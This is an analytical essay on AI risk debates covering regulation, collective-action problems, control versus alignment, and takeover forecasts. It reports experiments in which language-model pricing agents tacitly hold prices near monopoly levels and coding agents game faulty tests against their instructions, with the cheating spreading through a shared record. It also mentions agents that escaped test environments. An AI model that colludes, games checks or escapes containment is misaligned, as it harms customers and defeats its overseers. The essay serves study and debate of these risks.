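David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, shares Andreessen's fear that established companies will use regulation to shut out competitors, and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that compliance costs are fixed, so big developers can absorb them and small ones can't. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, for example, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them at its recent rate, while a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would spend half of its revenue.

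Legislators could answer much of this objection by exempting small companies. But small open-weight models can be dangerous too, and a broad exemption would leave some of them outside the rules.

Some people who want regulation are also suspicious of the AI companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Anthropic had earlier called for a way to pause development, days after it filed to sell shares to the public, according to Scientific American.

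The companies' support for rules doesn't show whether they are trapped in a race or want to keep out competitors, because they would support rules in either case. It is more useful to ask whom each rule would slow down. The fixed cost of an audit is hardest on small companies. A required wait before using a new model for research would slow the leaders most, since they have the strongest models. Even so, leaders might welcome a wait that applied to everyone, because it could preserve their lead.

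Sacks prefers to rely on product liability to keep developers careful, without a system of official approval (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability could work like the fine. If a company that hurried had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and had to pay victims an extra $30 billion if it happened, its expected cost would be $3 billion. But courts would have to trace the accident to that company, and the company would have to survive to pay, so liability is weakest against the largest accidents. Sacks also thinks that fear of AI is becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If the danger is as small as he believes, there is much less reason for any rule.

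Companies could instead agree among themselves. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged them to do so, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. Antitrust law is one difficulty, because competitors who agree to delay their products look very much like a cartel. An OpenAI employee raised the antitrust concern when signing the July letter.

### Pricing software that stops competing

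Price competition has the same structure as the race, except that it benefits the public. Two shops would both earn more if both kept their prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other, so customers pay less. Antitrust law forbids the shops from agreeing to keep prices high, but software that sets their prices may produce the same result without any agreement.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, trying different prices and keeping a running estimate of how profitable each was. They learned to charge more than competing firms normally would, without exchanging messages. When one program cut its price, the other charged low prices for several rounds, then gradually raised them. Sceptics doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed long, costly training and competitors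 could easily exploit them.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two simulated firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it cooperate or avoid a price war. The agents could not communicate, and neither was told that its rival was a machine.

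Each product cost $1 to make. The demand formula implies that ordinary competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. The monopoly price is 31 per cent higher and would raise profits by about half. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. When the instructions stressed profit, total profit came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

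The agents' plans rarely mentioned price wars, but when they did, they nearly always described them as something to avoid. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The main results also held with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing software. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a related experiment in which agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

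In real markets, new sellers can enter, customers don't follow a formula, and a manager may overrule the software. Several airlines, including Delta, have adopted generative AI for pricing, and Fish and colleagues cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups (the gap between price and cost) faster. But that alone doesn't show collusion, since the software may have found customers who were willing to pay more.

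The firms in these experiments got the profits they wanted, and the harm fell only on their customers. But nobody told the software to coordinate, which makes it harder to apply a law that depends on finding an agreement. Daniel Glad, an official at the American Justice Department, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." People who hold the amplification view can reply that AI gives every firm the equivalent of a clever manager, since clever managers behave in much the same way. In research that Fish and colleagues discuss, managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others undercut their rivals and earned less.

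### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work for the same organisation can also lead one another to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered all of them, recording the plans and predictions beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

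Vaid found that 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

No one had planted a cheat in these teams, but 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

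Cheating spread between AI agents even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code also cheated. They may have copied the cheats because rejected code still shows how to pass the faulty test.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record didn't label a cheat as accepted, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

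Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, the share of cheaters had risen from 11 to 30 per cent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Neighbours may not explain the whole difference, because some problems could make every agent more likely to cheat. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause and effect.

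Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating doesn't always spread. The habit could also be short-lived, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Even so, a developer who tested the OpenAI model only by itself would have expected 7 per cent of agents to cheat, but 94 per cent might have cheated in a team.

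### Whether AI only speeds up old problems

One can argue that AI merely speeds up what economists call collective-action problems, such as overfishing, arms races, and petrol stations watching each other's prices. Much of this is right, since the payoff table would fit two trawler companies just as well, and people also break rules more readily after seeing others do it.

Speed still matters, because the remedies take time. Suppose a regulator needs 90 days to examine a new model. If developers produce one a year, the regulator finishes long before the next arrives. If AI research shortens the interval to 30 days, developers are three models ahead by the time it finishes. The companies' incentives are the same as before, but the old remedy no longer works. (AI could make the regulator faster too, if somebody pays for it.)

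In a large system, one bad example in a shared file can reach thousands of agents before any person reads it. But having many agents doesn't seem to cause bad behaviour by itself. When the record was empty, Vaid found 2 cheaters among 159 agents in teams of 256, and none among 155 agents in teams of seven.

The biggest difference may come from many organisations using copies of the same model. Suppose 100 banks each use an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. If the systems fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they are copies that always react identically, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail on the same day. Both cases average one failure a day, so testing a single bank's system would not reveal whether the systems are likely to fail together.

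Real copies lie in between, because they receive different information and can answer the same question differently, as they did in the nuclear scenarios. Shared failures existed before language models and still occur in other software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Copies also have an advantage, since a developer who corrects one can correct them all. Agents don't have to be copies to keep prices high, because the pricing experiments worked with different kinds of software.

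People don't always know how to solve old problems. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after years of overfishing, and tens of thousands of people lost their work. The fishing companies had wanted to catch cod for as long as possible, but they caught too many to continue, and AI played no part.

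## Testing the assumptions behind optimistic forecasts

Optimists about security, war, work and power use different arguments, but four assumptions keep appearing in them:

- Past panics about technology were wrong, so the alarm about AI is probably wrong too.
- Society can adapt as fast as AI spreads.
- People will stay in control of the AI systems they deploy.
- Large average benefits can outweigh a small chance of disaster.

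All four have held for some technologies. The difficulty is knowing whether they will hold for AI.

### Which past panics count

In his essay for a16z, Andreessen writes that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. He concedes that many technologies did cause harm, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. But he concludes that AI won't cause mass unemployment, because people feared outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

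Stated carefully, the argument for optimism is that few past warnings of great harm came true, so a new one deserves a low probability without specific evidence. This is a sensible starting point. For example, in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers adopted better crops.

How low the probability should be depends on which warnings one counts. Andreessen relies on Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics, which leaves out warnings that came true. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before governments noticed. He was right, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. If a historian found 50 false alarms in an archive of panics and 20 sound warnings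 in medical journals, 29 per cent of the warnings would have been right, but someone who looked only at the archive would conclude that none were.

Other warnings look mistaken because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and the worst never happened. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, 2013) examined 88 cases that critics had cited as needless alarms about health or the environment, and found that only four clearly were. Many of the rest were real dangers or still unsettled. The study appeared in a European Environment Agency report that favours precaution, but it shows how much the count of false alarms can change when someone checks the cases.

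Extinction is a special problem because nobody survives to record it. Imagine 1,000 planets that each develop 20 dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 818 planets survive. If the chance is 10 per cent, about 122 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find that no technology has ever killed everyone there. Philosophers disagree about how much survival should reassure the survivors. Smaller disasters and near misses are better evidence because people live to count them. For example, the false missile alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 suggests that nuclear weapons have been more dangerous than the absence of a nuclear war implies.

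Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts about one wave of alarm about AI a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Lambert (2026) points out in *Where I stand on RSI* that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on the predicted dates. This is a good reason to distrust the next predicted date, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself, since most of those warnings concerned what stronger models would do, and those models did not exist yet.

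### How fast society adapts

Optimists about adaptation expect people to develop the skills, rules and defences they need before a new AI capability does widespread harm. The best case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and expect people to shape the result. They call those technologies normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

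They distinguish four stages that often get confused. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the slower process in which organisations and laws change around it. A model that reads X-rays well is an invention, but a hospital can't use it until somebody connects it to the patient records, doctors learn when to trust it, and insurers decide who pays for its mistakes. Improving the model doesn't remove most of those delays.

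*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay, reports that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. One widely sold tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

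In 2025, members of the AI Futures Project replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The reply argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. It also argues that AI companies, governments and armies matter far more than other users. An AI company, for example, needs no regulator's permission to use its newest model for research.

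Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that people often don't use the AI they have access to. Almost a year after ChatGPT users got models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of them used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys of doctors are hard to reconcile, and both are now old. But the absence of mass unemployment by mid-2026 is more consistent with slow diffusion than with the more dramatic predictions.

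Slow diffusion gives much less protection against crime than against sudden job losses. Suppose a new model can find flaws in old hospital software. A criminal can start using it this week, while the hospital needs nine months to approve and install a replacement, leaving patients' records exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker needn't go through the slow process of organisational adoption. To deal with misuse, they rely instead on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

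They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) notes that it is also normal for a technology to go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Coal mining, his example, killed a great many people before society adapted. More than 3,000 American coal miners died at work in 1907, and federal inspectors gained the right to enter mines only in 1941.

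The assumption would fail if a harm spread widely before the remedy arrived. The PHP emergency came close to this, and an engineered disease would be a much harder test because vaccines take far longer than software repairs.

### Control without matching the machine's intelligence

People can expect to stay in control of AI even if they think it will become more capable than they are. A shop owner who knows nothing about accounting can still employ an accountant, require a second signature on large payments and hire an auditor. Narayanan and Kapoor think control of AI can work similarly. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that what matters is power (the ability to change one's surroundings), not intelligence. They recommend auditing systems before use, monitoring them during use and giving each one access only to what its task requires. They expect this kind of supervision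 to make up a growing share of human work.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An agent that can pay bills of up to $500 can't lose a million dollars in one payment, whatever its goals. Such limits also protect against mistakes and fraud, which is an advantage over methods that depend on giving the model good goals.

Their critics at the AI Futures Project agree that limits like these are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubt that they will hold against much more capable AI. They compare the difference to that between an ordinary hacker and a national spy agency. Good passwords stop most hackers, but a spy agency may bribe an employee or replace a phone to get data, so organisations that face one also have to worry about whom they can trust. Similarly, the critics would rather build AI whose goals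 give it no reason to get past the limits than rely on the limits.

By November 2025 the two groups agreed on a good deal. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they jointly state that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They still disagree about whether control can work without alignment once AI surpasses the best humans at nearly everything.

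The clearest refutation of the theory would be an AI system that escaped competent containment and kept operating while its owners tried to stop it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports three major incidents by September 2026 in which agents got out of their test environments and acted without authorisation. These incidents show that real containment is weaker than the theory requires, but the developers could still switch the agents off.

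Control can also fail because people give it up. An audit helps an employer only if the employer reads it. Officers who reportedly approved targets in Gaza in 20 seconds had the authority to refuse, and competition may push companies and armies to check even less. Optimists therefore need to show both that people can supervise AI and that they will keep doing so when their rivals don't.

### What changed by November 2026

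Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay gave little space to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each model builds a better one. They thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles are outside the AI itself. Drug trials, for instance, take years no matter how clever the chemist is. But they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement.

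Kapoor and Narayanan now treat the possibility of AI self-improvement as a research priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new organisation whose research agenda begins with measuring progress towards self-improvement. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change". They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and use every obstacle to keep AI out, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

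Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and still treat alignment as only one defence among many, but their argument is now less reassuring. In 2025 they treated slow institutions mainly as a reason to expect time to adjust. In 2026 they also say that these institutions need serious reform to do their job, and they call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences. If they are right about the neglect, nobody should assume that society will adapt by itself.

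Narayanan, the best-known defender of the claim that control is achievable, had already described a limit to that claim in a note of September 2026. He expects no sudden jump even if AI can do every task that people can specify, because people will still have to decide what the tasks are and connect them. He considers this human bottleneck essential for control. He thinks control could break down in a closed loop, where AI develops its successors without people, and he suggests regulating that loop directly. Some companies are trying to automate much of that development work.

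### Average benefits and rare disasters

One assumption behind optimistic forecasts is that a decision is worth taking if its expected benefits (each benefit multiplied by its probability) exceed its expected harms. Societies routinely accept rare harms for common benefits. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet almost nobody wants to ban cars. Delaying AI would also mean that some people die of diseases it might have helped to cure.

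Judging a technology by its average outcome works well when society can recover from the losses, as it can from car crashes, but badly when a loss is permanent. Suppose a technology makes the world 20 per cent richer every year but has a 1 per cent annual chance of ending civilisation. After 100 years, average wealth across all possible outcomes is about 30 million times its starting level, but that average comes entirely from the 37 per cent of outcomes in which civilisation survives.

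The same arithmetic can mislead pessimists. If any imaginable chance of extinction outweighs every benefit, anyone can justify blocking anything by describing a remote catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk have no foundation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call such a risk speculative, meaning the true risk might be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out an impact that year.

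Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nuclear war, which the two don't call speculative, is hardly better understood. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project also points out that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to plan for. That is a good example of the harm that waiting for certainty can do, but it is only one example, and the project chose it knowing how it ended. An archive of mistaken panics has the same weakness, because its cases are also chosen with hindsight.

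If nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster, we can't say whether AI's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. It is more useful to compare two ways of getting the benefits, such as releasing a system now or waiting 90 days for a safety test. Waiting would lose only 90 days of benefits, so even a small reduction in a permanent risk may justify it.

Precaution also has drawbacks. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to argue for measures that help whether or not the fear proves right, such as better security for hospitals and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They add that restricting dangerous models gains only a few months, because open-weight models are not far behind.

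### Whether anyone's predictions can be tested

Andreessen calls the fear of human extinction from AI unscientific and asks what would falsify it. No one would survive extinction to confirm the prediction, but people with a view about AI usually expect other things to happen first, and observers can check those.

Some pessimistic predictions have failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising in 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many people expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, but this had not happened by September 2025. They also cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried to describe the world of 2026. He was very accurate about the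 technology but, as he has acknowledged, mostly wrong about its social effects.

*AI 2027* itself is harder to grade. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another of its authors, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Extra detail makes any story less likely to come true as written. When they published it in April 2025, the authors' median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

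Marc Andreessen predicted that AI might bring the greatest economic boom of all time, with record growth in jobs and wages. No such jobs boom has occurred, and hiring of young people has fallen in the most exposed occupations. He can reply that his prediction applied only if governments let AI spread, but that condition makes the prediction hard to falsify, because there will always be some regulation to blame.

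Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting political events. That prediction has barely held so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026.

Both camps made one of the worst predictions in a joint statement, where they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Whether mathematics counts as science is arguable, but few readers of the statement would have expected this by 2026.

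| Prediction | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon make radiologists unnecessary | Hinton, 2016 | Wrong so far |
| AI's abilities and social effects in 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Mostly right on abilities, mostly wrong on effects |
| Training can produce harmful behaviour nobody requested | Pessimists | Right, though far short of a takeover |
| Record growth in jobs and wages | Andreessen, 2023 | Not so far |
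| AI won't clearly beat trained teams at political forecasting | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Right so far, narrowly |
| No independent AI discoveries by early 2029 | Both camps, 2025 | Wrong, at least in mathematics |

This small selection is not a fair sample of either side, but people have tended to underestimate the technology and overestimate its immediate effects on society. That pattern fits the argument about slow diffusion. It is less reassuring about dangers that come directly from what AI can do, such as attacks on software.

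### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events, and the other two were experts. All 11 concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

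Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Hardly anyone persuaded anyone else. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4's release.

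The concerned group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Both also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 it would surpass people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. When asked in which year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

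The two groups disagreed because they had different ideas about what to treat as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. But much of the dispute was about timing, since the groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable in that period.

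The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This directly answers Andreessen, because the concerned participants said they would worry less if no such ability appeared. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

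The study was small, and its funder's staff helped recruit the concerned group, so its medians don't represent experts in general. It is better evidence of how people disagree. Even the sceptics did not dismiss the danger, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

People take superforecasters' low estimates seriously because of their record on other questions, but their record on AI is poor. In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters and experts predicted how AI would perform on several tests. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to results that occurred. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical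 Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had expected in about 2035 and the experts in about 2030.

Anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk rests on slow AI progress should therefore raise it. But test scores don't show that the superforecasters underestimated the risk, which depends on much more than those scores. Experts may overestimate it, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

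Expert surveys give figures between those of the two groups in the exchange. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The more recent Delphi study found higher probabilities for several risks, but these were for much less extreme harms, such as a million deaths. Answers vary enormously between respondents, so a median is a poor guide to how confident experts are.

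### Two forecasts from the same week

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, soon after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that even an American president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the army.

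Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts it near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no steps to prevent it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). Together, these figures imply that the risk would rise to about 25 per cent a year in the second and third years. He expects it to rise because AI may soon speed up its own development. He also gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year (interview with Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

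In their statement, Kapoor and colleagues give no probability of an AI takeover, but they expect slow human institutions to limit how much even very capable AI changes society. They also say AI is improving rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The year's mathematical proofs by AI don't contradict this, because a computer can check a proof but can't judge whether a research question was worth asking.

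The evidence on self-improvement is consistent with both forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and removed the evidence METR had found most useful. If the estimate is right, AI added nearly ten months' worth of progress in a year. That is a large effect, but an explosion would require each improvement to produce a further acceleration, and one year's figure isn't enough to tell whether that will happen.

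Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code yet release products only moderately faster, which Narayanan's note gives as a reason for doubt. If AI companies automate most of their research and progress barely speeds up, that would count heavily against Christiano's view. Kapoor and colleagues' view would be weaker if AI agents started to produce open-ended research that reviewers accept and each generation of models arrived sooner than the last.

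The absence of a takeover would be much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks the true risk for the next year is equally likely to be Christiano's 10 per cent or zero. After a year without a takeover, that person should still give Christiano's figure a 47 per cent chance of being right. Starting from the same even odds, his forecast of 50 per cent over three years without precautions would still have a 33 per cent chance of being right if no takeover occurred. If companies do take precautions, the three-year forecast won't have been tested.
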